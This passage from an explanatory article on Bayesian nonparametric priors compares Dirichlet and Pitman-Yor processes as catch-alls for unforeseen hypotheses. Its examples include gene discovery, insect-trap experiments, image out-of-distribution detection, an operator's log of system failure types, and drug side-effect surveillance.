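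Aronowitz reports an objection by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who argue that a new hypothesis should often change the old odds. In Aronowitz's version, you find pears in the fridge and think your roommate probably went shopping. Then you notice that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to you that they came from a farm. Your roommate always shops at a big supermarket, so it now seems less likely that your roommate bought them.

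The same thing happens in the restaurant. The rule keeps the odds between the original two hypotheses at more than three million to one, but both assumed that the strips work. If the strips are contaminated, the results carry no information about the kitchen. Provided that contamination is equally likely in both kinds of kitchen, the probability that the kitchen is careless then falls from almost 100% to about 50%, its value before any tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn can reply that their rule applies to statistical hypotheses about the test results, and that "the kitchen is careless" is a different claim. That reply is consistent, but the inspector was asking about the kitchen.

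### Theories made to fit

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that if a standard Bayesian gives the true theory a positive prior, their forecasts will converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that, for someone who follows Wenmackers and Romeijn, this guarantee holds from the moment the true theory joins the list if only finitely many theories are added after it, but can fail if new ones never stop arriving.

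The silent version fails easily. Suppose that a source produces 1s 90% of the time and 0s 10% of the time, and that the true theory is already on the list. False theories keep arriving, each of which predicts that the next result will be 0, and the person gives each a posterior of 20%, which the rules of the silent version allow. Every time one arrives, the forecast for 0 is at least 20%, when it should be 10%.

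Sterkenburg and de Heide also consider the hybrid version, in which the reserve of prior probability, τ, has a definite value. A fixed reserve does not prevent this problem. Suppose that a coin is fair and the fair-coin theory has nearly all the prior probability. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes a theory that gives probability 1 to exactly the sequence that came up and 90% to heads on the next toss. The new theory gets a prior of only one in 10,000 from the reserve. But the fair-coin theory gave the sequence a probability of about one in a million, so the new theory is now about 100 times as probable as the true one, and the forecast for heads jumps from 50% to nearly 90%.

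Further tosses will expose the false theory, but by then another can arrive that fits the longer record just as well. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's construction, each new theory gets half as much prior probability as the one before, so the reserve never runs out. In the simplest case, the gaps between arrivals need to grow by only about one toss each time for the forecasts to go wrong infinitely often. The danger here is that later theories get too much probability, the opposite of Earman's worry.

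Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that people normally look for new theories only when the old ones fit badly, and they suggest adding a rule about when to look. The threat is still plausible, because a language model that proposes new formulas after each batch of data, as in the system of Yuh and colleagues, could keep producing theories fitted to the latest batch for as long as someone runs it, even after finding a good one.

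Their repair is to treat a new theory, when it joins the list, as though it had forecast the earlier data exactly as well as the person did. Its posterior on arrival therefore equals its prior, and it can gain probability only by forecasting later data better than its rivals. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, if the priors also come from a fixed reserve, the forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities once the true theory is on the list. They conjecture that forecasts about the more distant future converge too.

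The restaurant example shows the drawback. If contaminated strips are added to the list of hypotheses with a prior of 5%, the five positives have no effect and the probability stays at 5%. Each further positive multiplies the odds of contamination against a careless kitchen by 5, so contamination becomes the more probable explanation after two more positives and is about 160 times as probable after five. Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector needed no more dishes to favour contamination.

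The better treatment depends on the theory. Ignoring the old data is right for a theory built to fit 20 particular coin tosses. It seems wasteful for the theory that the strips are contaminated, a simple idea that anyone could have stated before the first test. The repair treats both theories alike. An inspector can order more dishes to get new data, but an operator who suspects forgery does not want to wait for two more forged signatures.

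### Intervals for unknown categories

One can give the catch-all a range of probabilities instead of leaving it without a number. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considers someone who draws marbles from a closed bag without knowing which colours it contains. Walley wants the person's inferences not to depend on how they list the colours, but the usual Bayesian priors for ignorance fail this requirement.

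Walley's solution, described by Bernard (2006) in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, is to update every Dirichlet prior of total strength s by Bayes' rule and report the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. The priors differ only in how they divide s among the colours. A colour that has come up n_k times in n draws gets a probability between n_k/(n + s) and (n_k + s)/(n + s). Before the first draw, the range for each colour is 0 to 1.

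For the log of 100 episodes, with s = 1, the probability of "stopped early" ranges from 59.4% to 60.4%, and the probability of a type not yet seen ranges from 0 to 1/101, or 0.99%. A Dirichlet process with θ = 1 gives 1/101 as its estimate of the probability of a new cluster, but here 1/101 is only the upper limit. *Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) explains that such limits can be read as prices. Someone with this range would pay nothing for a bet that returns $100 if episode 101 is of a new type, and would sell the bet for 99 cents or more.

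The choice of s limits how open the person is. Bernard shows that as s grows without limit, the set comes to include every possible prior over the shares of the colours, and the range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the data. Bernard comments, "You never learn anything!" The inspector's difficulty with "something else" is similar. A set that excludes nothing gives no forecast, so a catch-all must leave out some possibilities if it is to learn from data.

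Coolen and Augustin collect several complaints about Walley's model. After a single observation with s = 1, the probability that the next one is of the same type is at least 50%, which seems high for someone who started out ignorant. The probability range for a new type also doesn't depend on how many types have appeared so far, and it is the same for one particular unseen type as for all unseen types combined.

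They propose a different model, in which each type is one segment of a wheel and an arrow spins and stops at random. The 100 episodes are 100 lines that cut the wheel into 100 slices, and the next spin is equally likely to land in any slice. Lines of the same type lie side by side, so an unseen type can fit only in a slice between two lines of different types. The log has five types and therefore five such slices, so the probability that the next episode is a new type is between 0 and 5%. With 50 types in 100 episodes, it would be between 0 and 50%. For one named type that has never occurred, such as a forged signature, the range is 0 to 1% in either case.

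These upper limits behave sensibly and, unlike the Dirichlet process's probability of a new type, rise when surprises are common. The lower limit for a new type is 0 in both models, even if every one of the 100 episodes was the first of its type. Both models also assume that the order of the episodes carries no information. They are open only to new categories, which is narrower than the openness of Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all.

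### A Dirichlet process as the catch-all

We can answer Barnard's question by making the catch-all a nonparametric prior, such as a Dirichlet process, and placing it beside the listed theories. This prior gives every sequence of observations a definite probability, so Bayes' rule can raise or lower the catch-all's probability like that of any other hypothesis. The prior also seems broad enough to represent "something else".

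A theorem that goes back to Ferguson's 1973 paper makes this breadth precise. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. Suppose Q is a distribution of a single observation, and its support lies inside the support of the base distribution. Then, for any positive θ, the Dirichlet process has a positive probability of generating a distribution that agrees with Q to within any given tolerance above 0 on any finite set of intervals whose endpoints have probability 0 under Q. The support of a bell curve is the whole line, so with a bell curve as the base the theorem covers every distribution on the line. If the base is confined to positive numbers, the process can never come close to a distribution that puts half its probability on negative numbers.

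A positive probability can still be extremely small. If θ = 1 and the base distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, the probability that the process generates a distribution with between 9% and 11% of its mass in each of ten equal intervals is about 4 in 10¹⁷. Data can overcome the low prior probability, because the forecast moves toward the observed frequencies as observations accumulate.

The theorem is about the distribution of one observation, so the Dirichlet-process catch-all still leaves out a sequence that alternates forever. Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all includes that sequence but, unlike the Dirichlet process, has no likelihood. Giving the catch-all a likelihood makes it one more theory on the list, and a careful reasoner would want another catch-all beside it.

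A Dirichlet process also works poorly as the catch-all when measurements never repeat. Suppose the listed theory is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the catch-all is a Dirichlet process with θ = 1 and the same bell curve as its base distribution. Now suppose ten readings are all different. Under the Dirichlet process, the probability that ten draws all differ is 1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/10, or one in 3,628,800. If they do all differ, they are distributed exactly like ten draws from the bell curve. The readings therefore favour the bell curve by 3.6 million to one, even if every one is near 6. This is because the comparison depends only on the absence of repeats, not on how well the bell curve fits.

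Statisticians who test a model against a nonparametric alternative therefore often use priors that generate smooth distributions. Berger and Guglielmi (2001), in *Bayesian and conditional frequentist testing of a parametric model versus nonparametric alternatives*, use a Polya tree. This prior splits the line in two, then splits each part in two, and so on, and randomly draws the share of probability that goes to each side of every split. If the splits fall at the listed model's median, quartiles and so on, the model divides the probability equally at every split. The random shares vary around one half, and vary less at finer splits, which keeps the resulting distribution continuous.

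The first split shows how the test works. Suppose that 17 of 20 readings lie above the model's median. Under the model, this particular sequence of readings above and below the median has probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. If the share above the median could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the probability is one in 23,940, so the data favour the alternative by about 44 to 1. With ten readings on each side, they would favour the model by 3.7 to 1. Berger and Guglielmi recommend default settings for the many choices in the tree, and show that one can also read the procedure as a conditional frequentist test. Such a test gives error probabilities that depend on the data and, unlike the p-values of conventional significance tests, can be interpreted as real error rates.

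Verdinelli and Wasserman (1998), in *Bayesian goodness-of-fit testing using infinite-dimensional exponential families*, instead add a random smooth curve to the logarithm of the model's density. The method has one setting to choose, for which they suggest a default based on simulations. Both methods can favor the alternative even when no one has specified what is wrong with the model. A catch-all is meant to allow this, but the alternative is only a better-fitting distribution.

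### Five positive tests

Repeats are no problem for the inspector, whose tests have only two results. The catch-all can be an unknown infection rate, with all values from 0 to 100% equally likely. This is a Dirichlet process with θ = 2 and a base distribution that gives each result a probability of one half. The probability of five positives, averaged over these rates, is 1/6.

| Infection rate | Prior | Probability of five positives | Posterior |
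| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 47.5% | 0.0000000001 | below 0.000001% |
| 20% | 47.5% | 0.00032 | 1.8% |
| Unknown, 0 to 100% | 5% | 0.167 | 98.2% |

The catch-all rises from 5% to 98% because neither listed rate predicted anything like the results. The conclusion does not depend much on the 5% prior, since a prior of 0.1% would still have risen to 51%. Unlike Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector, this one did not have to think of a new theory first, and the old evidence counts in full.

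The nonparametric catch-all helps show that the listed explanations have failed, and it also improves forecasts. With only the two listed rates, the inspector would be nearly certain that the rate is 20% and would give the sixth dish a 20% chance of testing positive. With the catch-all, that chance is about 85%.

The 98% does not help the inspector decide what to do, because it covers both a kitchen that infects every dish and a packet of contaminated strips. Both make every test positive, so no number of positive dishes can change the odds between them. If the kitchen is the cause, the next customers may fall seriously ill, but if the strips are, the food may be safe and the inspector should throw the strips away.

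The inspector could find out by testing something known to be clean, such as a sealed bottle of sterile water. Only contaminated strips would turn positive. But the idea for this test comes from considering two particular explanations, and the unknown rate represents neither. If the inspector entered the water in the model as a sixth dish, the model would give an 85% chance of a positive result whether the fault lay in the food or in the strips.

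## Does the probability match how often new kinds turn up?

The new-cluster probability is a forecast, so observations can test it. Suppose 1,000 operators have logs like the one with five types, and each forecasts a 3.5% chance of a new type in episode 101. If the forecast is accurate, about 35 of them should see one. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have run related tests on genes, human guesses and photographs.

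### Counting the types seen once

The usual benchmark is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised in the 1940s and which needs no prior. It estimates the chance of a new type as the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If you take one episode out of the log and treat it as the next to arrive, it is new only if no other episode shares its type. That is true only of the alarm episode, 1 of the 100, so the estimate is 1%. The Dirichlet process with θ = 1 gives almost the same probability, 1/101.

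The estimate assumes only that the episodes are independent draws from one source, but it can be badly wrong for rare types. The same method puts the total probability of all types seen once at twice the number of types seen twice, divided by n. No type in the log has exactly two episodes, so the method gives a second alarm episode a probability of 0. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for "species-sampling" problems*, call such results absurd and explain that the Pitman-Yor rule acts as a smoothed Good-Turing estimate. In a long record from a Pitman-Yor source, roughly a fraction d of the types will have occurred exactly once, so the main part of the Pitman-Yor formula, dK/n, is close to the Good-Turing estimate.

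The two differ when the record is not typical under the prior. The table compares three logs, each with 100 episodes and five types. The last column uses θ = 0 and the d that makes each log most probable.

| Episodes per type | Good-Turing | Pitman-Yor, θ = 1, d = 0.5 | Pitman-Yor, θ = 0, fitted d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0% | 3.5% | 1.0% (d = 0.20) |
| 60, 25, 10, 4, 1 | 1% | 3.5% | 1.3% (d = 0.26) |
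| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4% | 3.5% | 2.9% (d = 0.58) |

With a fixed discount, the forecast does not depend on how the episodes divide among the types. Fitting the discount makes the forecast depend on this too, which largely answers the objection that logs with very different divisions should not get the same forecast.

### New genes in tomato flowers

Geneticists can read random fragments of the genes active in a tissue, but each reading costs money, so they want to know how many new genes another batch will reveal. Lijoi, Prünster and Walker (2008), in *Bayesian nonparametric estimators derived from conditional Gibbs structures*, tested the Pitman-Yor process on 2,586 readings from tomato flower buds. These contained 1,825 distinct genes, 1,434 of which appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next reading shows a new gene is 55.5%. The Pitman-Yor estimate, with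 the fitted settings d = 0.612 and θ = 741, is 55.8%.

The test used ten random samples of 1,000 readings. Each forecast of the number of new genes in the other 1,586 readings used θ and d fitted to that sample. The true number was close to 1,000 every time, and the forecasts were off by 24.5 genes on average. The 95% intervals contained the true number for nine of the ten samples.

The Dirichlet process would have done worse. Fitted to the first sample, which contained 825 genes, it has a θ of about 2,200 and predicts about 890 new genes. The Pitman-Yor process predicted 1,017, and the actual number was 1,000. The Dirichlet process predicts too few because its probability of a new gene falls too fast as readings accumulate.

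This is good evidence that the Pitman-Yor reserve can work as a forecast under favourable conditions. Each sample and the readings to be predicted from it came from a random split of the same collection, so conditions could not change between them. More than half of the readings were of new genes, so the test also had many discoveries to count. An operator with a reserve of 1% or less has far fewer to count.

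Researchers have run similar tests on genetic variants, the places where a person's genome differs from a standard reference. One genome contains many variants, so they use a related prior that gives every possible variant its own frequency. In *More for less*, Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues (2019) forecast the number of new variants in a follow-up study from a small pilot study. On cancer and human genome data, their forecasts were competitive with the best existing methods when both studies used the same conditions. Once the prior's settings are fixed, the pilot study affects the forecast only through its size, as with the Dirichlet process, so they stress that learning the settings from the data is critical.

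*Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation* (2021) tests a variation on this prior with eight human populations. For each population, the researchers generated 50 data sets from the recorded variant frequencies, fitted the model to 50 or 100 people, and forecast the variants in everyone else. With these small samples, the forecasts were often at least as accurate as those of rival methods. The simulated people were independent draws from one fixed set of frequencies, so the source could not change in this test either.

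### What a longer record can settle

All these forecasts rely on fitted settings, so it matters whether data can determine them. Balocchi and colleagues prove that if the data come from a Pitman-Yor process with a positive discount, the estimate of d converges to the true value as the record grows, but the estimate of θ does not. No other method of estimating θ converges either, even when d is known.

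This is because θ controls how the long-run pace of new types varies from one run to another, and a single record, however long, shows only one run. Estimating θ from it is like estimating the average height of a population from one person, where measuring that person more precisely doesn't help. If an analyst puts a prior on θ, that choice still influences the estimate after any amount of data.

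The result for d is more robust. Even if the source is not a Pitman-Yor process, the estimate converges to a number that describes how long the tail of rare types is, provided that the rare types follow a power law closely enough. The ten tomato samples are consistent with this, since the fitted d ranged only from 0.65 to 0.78, while the fitted θ ranged from 254 to 583.

When d is 0, the data do determine θ, because the number of types divided by log n converges to it, though very slowly. With θ = 1, the estimate still has a standard error of about a third after 10,000 episodes, and halving that error would take about 10¹⁶ episodes.

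The choice of θ, which the data cannot determine, matters more when the record contains fewer types. With 224 types in 10,000 episodes and d = 0.5, raising θ from 1 to 5 changes the chance of a new type only from 1.13% to 1.17%. With five types in 10,000 episodes and d = 0.05, the same increase in θ raises it from 0.012% to 0.052%. The guarantee for d does not help much here, since a system with only ten ways to fail has no long tail to measure.

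Balocchi and colleagues used simulations to test forecasts made with fitted settings. The median error in the predicted chance of a new type was below 7% of the true value for data from a Pitman-Yor process, and below 12% for data from another power law. Forecasts of how many new types a further sample would contain were less accurate, with median errors of up to 30% and 40% respectively.

### Two forecasts after 10,000 episodes

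The two priors give very different probabilities of a new type in a long log. After 10,000 episodes, the Dirichlet process with θ = 1 gives a new type a probability of 0.01%, whatever the log contains. Under the Pitman-Yor process with θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the expected number of types by then is 224, and if the log contains that many, the probability of a new type is 1.1%. Over the next 10,000 episodes, the Dirichlet process predicts an average of 0.7 new types, and the Pitman-Yor process predicts about 94.

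An operator can test these forecasts quickly. Under the Dirichlet process, the chance of five or more new types in those 10,000 episodes is less than one in 1,000, so a fifth new type would be strong evidence against it. The episodes already recorded may be enough for a test. With the Pitman-Yor settings, about 112 of the 224 types should have occurred exactly once, while under the Dirichlet process with θ = 1 the expected number of such types is one.

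A small reserve is much harder to confirm than to refute. If the next 10,000 episodes bring no new type, that barely rules out a steady rate of 0.03%, three times the Dirichlet forecast, because such a rate would produce no new types in that many episodes about 5% of the time. The test can catch a reserve that is far too small, but it cannot show that 0.01% is right rather than 0.02%.

### What people expect

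Psychologists have asked whether these rules describe human expectations. John Anderson's rational model of categorization (1991) assigns objects to categories in a way that is formally equivalent to the Dirichlet-process urn, and later models mostly kept that part. Navarro and Kemp's *None of the above* (2017) tested the urn rule against people's judgements. In two experiments, each with 200 online workers, they showed people the contents of imaginary insect traps and asked for the probability that the next insect would belong to a new species. The traps in the first experiment held one to six insects, in all 29 possible divisions into species. Those in the second held 12 insects from two to ten species, in 32 divisions. Navarro and Kemp analysed only the roughly 80% of participants whose answers followed a consistent pattern, as the others seemed to have reversed the scale or answered at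 random.

Adding an insect of a known species lowered people's estimates of the chance of a new species by 9.2 percentage points on average, and adding one of a new species raised them by 7.5 points. The Dirichlet process cannot produce the second effect, because the probability it assigns to a new species falls with every insect added.

Navarro and Kemp fitted six priors to the average answers, three with fixed settings and three that learn their settings from each trap's contents. The table gives each prior's typical error per trap in percentage points, calculated from its total squared error.

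| Prior | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirichlet, θ fixed | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| Dirichlet, θ learned | 3.8 | 14.2 |
| Discount only (θ = 0), d fixed | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Discount only (θ = 0), d learned | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Both settings fixed | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Both settings learned | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The differences among the last four rows are small, but the second experiment found a pattern that only the two priors with a learned discount can produce. People expected more new species from a trap with counts of 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 than from one with six pairs. A learned discount explains this because even counts are evidence for a low discount, and so for fewer new species. Suppose a trap holds two insects of species A and one of species B, and θ is 0. The next insect belongs to B with probability (1 − d)/3 and to A with probability (2 − d)/3. An insect of species B is three times as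 probable with d = 0.25 as with d = 0.75, so a split of two and two is good evidence for the lower discount. An insect of species A is only 1.4 times as probable with the lower value, so a split of three and one is much weaker evidence about d. The effect in people was modest, about 0.9 points for each insect moved from a common species to a rarer one.

These experiments show that people reason more like the Pitman-Yor rule than like the Dirichlet process. They do not show that people's forecasts are accurate, because the traps were invented and there was no next insect to check the forecasts against. The expectations were high. In the second experiment, the best-fitting fixed settings were d = 0.92 and θ = −0.25, which give a new species a 45% chance after 12 insects of six species. If there were two insects of each species, the Good-Turing estimate would be 0%. A 45% chance may be sensible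 for an unfamiliar place and a small sample, but testing that would require data from real traps.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

Computer scientists use similar mathematics to detect inputs unlike those a system was trained on. A standard method converts each image into a list of numbers and measures its Mahalanobis distance from each known class, which is the distance from the class's centre, scaled by how widely the class spreads in each direction. The relative version compares that distance with the distance from the centre of all the training data, and treats an image as unfamiliar if no known class fits it much better than the training data as a whole does.

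Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, prove that the Mahalanobis distance score closely tracks the odds of a new cluster in a Dirichlet process mixture. The proof assumes bell-curve components that all have the same spread, large classes, and class centres that are far apart relative to that spread. They also show that the log-odds of belonging to a known class equal a score minus a threshold, and that only the threshold depends on θ. Raising θ therefore makes every image more likely to be new without changing which images are most likely to be new.

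In the mixture of running times, with θ = 1 and 99 earlier readings, a reading of 4 had a 73% chance of belonging to a new cluster, and a reading of 3 had an 8% chance. Lowering θ to 0.1 reduces these chances to 22% and less than 1%, but their order stays the same.

Linderman and colleagues compared several mixtures with the distance score on OpenOOD, a set of public benchmarks. Each entry below is the percentage of cases in which a method ranks a random image from an unknown class as less familiar than a random image from a known class, so guessing would score 50. The unknown images resemble the known classes in the "near" tests but not in the "far" test. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes.

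| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| Mixture, same spread for all classes | 89.8 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 92.7 |
| Mixture, separate spread for each class | 90.6 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 86.3 |
| Mixture, simplified separate spreads | 88.3 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 90.7 |

The mixture with a shared spread matches the distance score almost exactly, as the theory predicts. The richer mixtures gain about one point on some tests and lose up to nine on others. Linderman and colleagues suspect that the separate spreads overfit the data, because each image is a list of several hundred numbers.

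These scores measure only ranking, so a method would get the same score with θ = 0.001 as with θ = 1,000. The results support the mixture as a detector of unfamiliar images, but they do not test whether its probability of a new class is right.

Willes, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Embeddings for Few-Shot Open World Recognition*, built an earlier system that comes closer to a running forecast. It sees one image at a time and gives a probability to each known class and to a new one. It then receives the correct label and, if the class is new, adds it to the list. Its prior over classes is the Chinese restaurant version of the Dirichlet process. Willes and colleagues argue that the ranking score is unreliable because it weighs missed new classes against false alarms differently for each classifier. On the H-measure, which removes this inconsistency, their system detected new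 classes up to 12% better than existing methods adapted to the task. The comparison covers the whole system, including how it represents images, so it does not isolate the prior's contribution.

### When the source changes

In the gene and variant tests so far, the new observations came from the same source as the old ones. Masoero and colleagues explain that if later samples differed systematically from earlier ones, the later samples would be hard to predict without knowing more about the difference.

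Suppose an operator with 10,000 recorded episodes of 224 types upgrades the system, and 5% of the new version's episodes are of types never seen before. After 100 more episodes, including five new types, the Dirichlet process with θ = 1 still gives a new type a probability of about 0.01%. The Pitman-Yor probability with d = 0.5 rises from 1.13% to 1.14%. Both estimates barely change because the priors pool the 100 new episodes with the earlier 10,000. Counting only the episodes since the upgrade would give an estimate of 5%, though with so few episodes the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

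The most direct evidence on differing sources comes from genetics. *Double trouble* (Shen, Masoero and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasting methods designed for one population can perform poorly when a study samples two populations that share only some variants, such as patients with two types of cancer.

Shen and colleagues also prove that an obvious repair, treating a variant's frequencies in the two populations as independent, fails. For discoveries never to run out, the prior must include infinitely many variants, nearly all of them extremely rare. If the frequencies are independent, infinitely many variants that are rare in the second population will be fairly common in the first, say above 1%. A single genome from the first population would then contain infinitely many variants, which is impossible. A workable model therefore has to link the two frequencies. Shen and colleagues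 propose one that does, with seven settings to learn, and report that it works well on real cancer and population data.

Their method needs a pilot sample from both populations. On the day of an upgrade, the operator has thousands of episodes from the old version and none from the new one, so the operator must assume how the two versions' failure rates are related. The old log cannot show whether the upgrade added a new way to fail.

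Some changes are easier to handle because their effects are known. Masoero and colleagues' model allows for a follow-up study that reads each genome more or less thoroughly than the pilot did. It separates how common a variant is from how likely the equipment is to detect it, and its forecasts stay accurate when the reading conditions change. An operator who improves the monitoring could do something similar. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.1% of episodes and the old monitor catches it half the time. The chance that it is missing from a log of 1,000 episodes is 61%, compared with 37% under a monitor that catches every case. To correct for the difference, the operator needs to know how often the old monitor missed faults.

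Deliberate testing causes a different problem. Suppose a tester spends 100 episodes on unusual inputs and finds 40 types that the 10,000 ordinary episodes never produced. If the operator adds these episodes to the log, the Pitman-Yor probability of a new type rises from 1.13% to 1.32%. But the tester has not changed how the system behaves in ordinary use, and 40 more types are now familiar, so the chance that the next ordinary episode is of an unfamiliar type cannot have risen. The tester's findings may still be a good reason to revise one's opinion of the system, because they show that it can fail in more ways than one would expect from the log. The urn rule cannot separate this evidence from the rate of new types in ordinary use, because it treats test and customer episodes as draws from the same source.

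### The sorting rule

In all these tests, the rule for what counted as a new type came from outside the model. The tomato study relied on matching genes, Navarro and Kemp gave each species a code, and the image benchmarks came with labels. The tests can show how often new types appear under such a rule, but not how likely the rule is to be wrong.

Researchers can sometimes model the errors of a rule they understand. To allow for reading errors, Masoero and colleagues record a variant only if enough readings of the same position disagree with the reference genome. Misreadings will look like new variants if the required number is too low, and real variants will go unrecorded if it is too high. The researchers can allow for these errors because the sources are familiar and the same position can be read many times.

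An operator's log is harder to check in this way. Suppose 40 episodes filed under "wrong recipient" actually involved forged signatures. A test that fits the prior to half of the log and forecasts the other half would not reveal the mistake, because the same person sorted both halves by the same rule. The forecast could be accurate for years while the forgeries went unnoticed. A second person who re-sorted some of the episodes without seeing the original labels might find the forgeries. The log would then have 225 types instead of 224, and the Pitman-Yor probability of a new type would rise from 1.130% to 1.135%.

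## What a new cluster says about harm

An operator can forecast new types accurately without knowing how much damage they will do. Suppose four of the 100 episodes in the log with five types caused harm. The system repeated a step in one, wrote to the wrong file in another, and sent data to the wrong recipient in the other two. What is the chance that episode 101 causes harm?

Under the Pitman-Yor prior, the answer is a sum of two parts:

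- for each known type, (n_k − d)/(n + θ) × r_k, added up over the types
- for a new type, (θ + dK)/(n + θ) × r_new

Here r_k is the estimated harm rate of type k, the share of its episodes that cause harm, and r_new is the rate for a type that has not yet appeared. The urn rule determines the fractions. The harm rates are cluster parameters, so their prior is the base distribution. A known type's episodes update its estimated rate, but a new type has none, so r_new is the mean of the base distribution.

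Let the base distribution be Beta(1, 9), a distribution over rates between 0 and 1 with a mean of 10%. It has the same effect as adding ten imaginary episodes, one of them harmful, to each type's record. A type with n_k episodes and h_k harms then has an estimated rate of (h_k + 1)/(n_k + 10). With θ = 1 and d = 0.5, the log gives these figures:

| Next episode | Chance | Harms so far | Estimated harm rate | Chance × rate |
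| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped early | 58.9% | 0 of 60 | 1.4% | 0.84% |
| Repeated a step | 24.3% | 1 of 25 | 5.7% | 1.39% |
| Wrong file | 9.4% | 1 of 10 | 10.0% | 0.94% |
| Wrong recipient | 3.5% | 2 of 4 | 21.4% | 0.74% |
| Alarm off | 0.5% | 0 of 1 | 9.1% | 0.05% |
| New type | 3.5% | none | 10.0% | 0.35% |

The known types contribute 4.0% to the probability of harm and the new type contributes 0.35%, for a total of 4.3%. If unseen types always caused harm, the new type would contribute 3.5% and the total would be 7.4%. If they never did, the total would be 4.0%. The width of this range equals the new-cluster probability, and the base distribution determines where the total falls within it.

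The width is useful because an operator who trusts the 3.5% can say that unforeseen types add at most 3.5 percentage points to the chance of harm, without knowing what those types are. The urn's settings can also have little effect on the total. With d = 0, the total is 4.3% for θ = 1 and 4.5% for θ = 5, although the chance of a new type is almost five times as high with θ = 5. The total hardly changes because raising θ moves probability from types that cause harm about 4% of the time to a new type with an assumed rate of 10%. θ matters more if new types always cause harm, in which case the two totals are 5.2% and 8.8%.

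Counting harms this way ignores their size. Suppose a harmful episode of a known type costs $1,000 on average, so the known types add about $40 to the expected cost of episode 101. If one new type in 1,000 costs $10 million per episode, such types add about $347, nearly nine times as much. A log of five types contains almost no information about a type that rare, so the 1-in-1,000 rate and the $10 million cost come from the base distribution. A base distribution for costs can also have an infinite mean, for example when the chance of exceeding a given cost only halves each time the cost doubles. The expected cost of the next episode is then infinite, even if the chance of a new type is tiny.

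### Learning the harm rate of types not yet seen

With a fixed base distribution, r_new stays the same no matter how many new types cause harm. Suppose episodes 101 to 103 each bring a new type, and all three cause harm. The chance that episode 104 brings another new type rises to 5/104, or 4.8%, but the harm rate for that type is still 10%.

The usual fix is to make the base distribution uncertain too. Suppose the operator starts with equal confidence in Beta(1, 9) and Beta(1, 1), under which every rate is equally likely. The harm record of the five known types is 68 times as probable under Beta(1, 9), so r_new starts at about 10.6%. A new type that causes harm in its first episode is five times as probable under Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 50% rather than 10%. After three such types, the odds favour Beta(1, 1) by almost 2 to 1, and r_new for the fourth rises to about 36%.

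This works only if the harm rates of all types, seen and unseen, are independent draws from one distribution, and there is some reason to doubt that even in this small log. The two types with more than 20 episodes caused harm once in 85 episodes, about 1%, while the three rarer types caused harm three times in 15, or 20%. A type that has not appeared in 100 episodes is probably rare, so 20% may be a better guess for r_new than 10%. Using 20% would double the new type's contribution to 0.7%. The pattern is plausible because operators tend to fix failures that are both common and harmful. Fifteen episodes are far too few to establish it, but the model could not use it anyway, because it draws a type's harm rate without regard to how common the type is.

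A handful of known types also provides little evidence about extreme harm rates. The harm record is only about 1.3 times as probable under Beta(0.5, 4), which has a mean of 11%, as under Beta(1, 9), so it barely distinguishes the two priors. Yet the chance that a new type causes harm more than half the time is 2.2% under Beta(0.5, 4) and 0.2% under Beta(1, 9).

### Side effects of medicines

Drug regulators face a version of this problem with far more data. Clinical trials are often too small, short or narrow to reveal every side effect (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025), so regulators keep monitoring medicines after they go on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from health workers, patients and drug companies in a database called FAERS.

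Hu, Huang and Tiwari (2015), in *Signal detection in FDA AERS database using Dirichlet process*, applied the Dirichlet process to these reports. For each pair of a drug and an event, such as a statin and muscle pain, they treated the number of reports as random, with a mean proportional to an unknown reporting rate. A rate of 1 means the event is reported with the drug about as often as it would be if the two were unrelated, and a rate of 5 means five times as often. They drew the rates from a Dirichlet process and learned both θ and the base distribution from the data, whereas several earlier methods assumed that the rates followed a distribution of a particular form. They compared the method with others in simulations, using measures such as false discoveries and power, then used it to look for side effects of statins in reports from 2006 to 2011.

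In *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (Huang and Chakraborty, 2026), each cluster is a level of excess reporting. The model uses a fixed list of 1,491 adverse event terms, with all other events pooled as "Other AE", and a gamma base distribution with mean 1. A new cluster opens when a drug-event pair has a reporting rate unlike the rates found so far.

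In a simplified example, 99 events have a rate of exactly 1 for some drug, and the hundredth has 2 expected reports. θ is 1, and the gamma distribution is exponential with mean 1. If 5 reports of the hundredth event arrive, the chance that it starts a new cluster is about 1%. The chance rises to 60% with 10 reports and 96% with 12, and with 12 the new cluster's estimated rate is 4.3.

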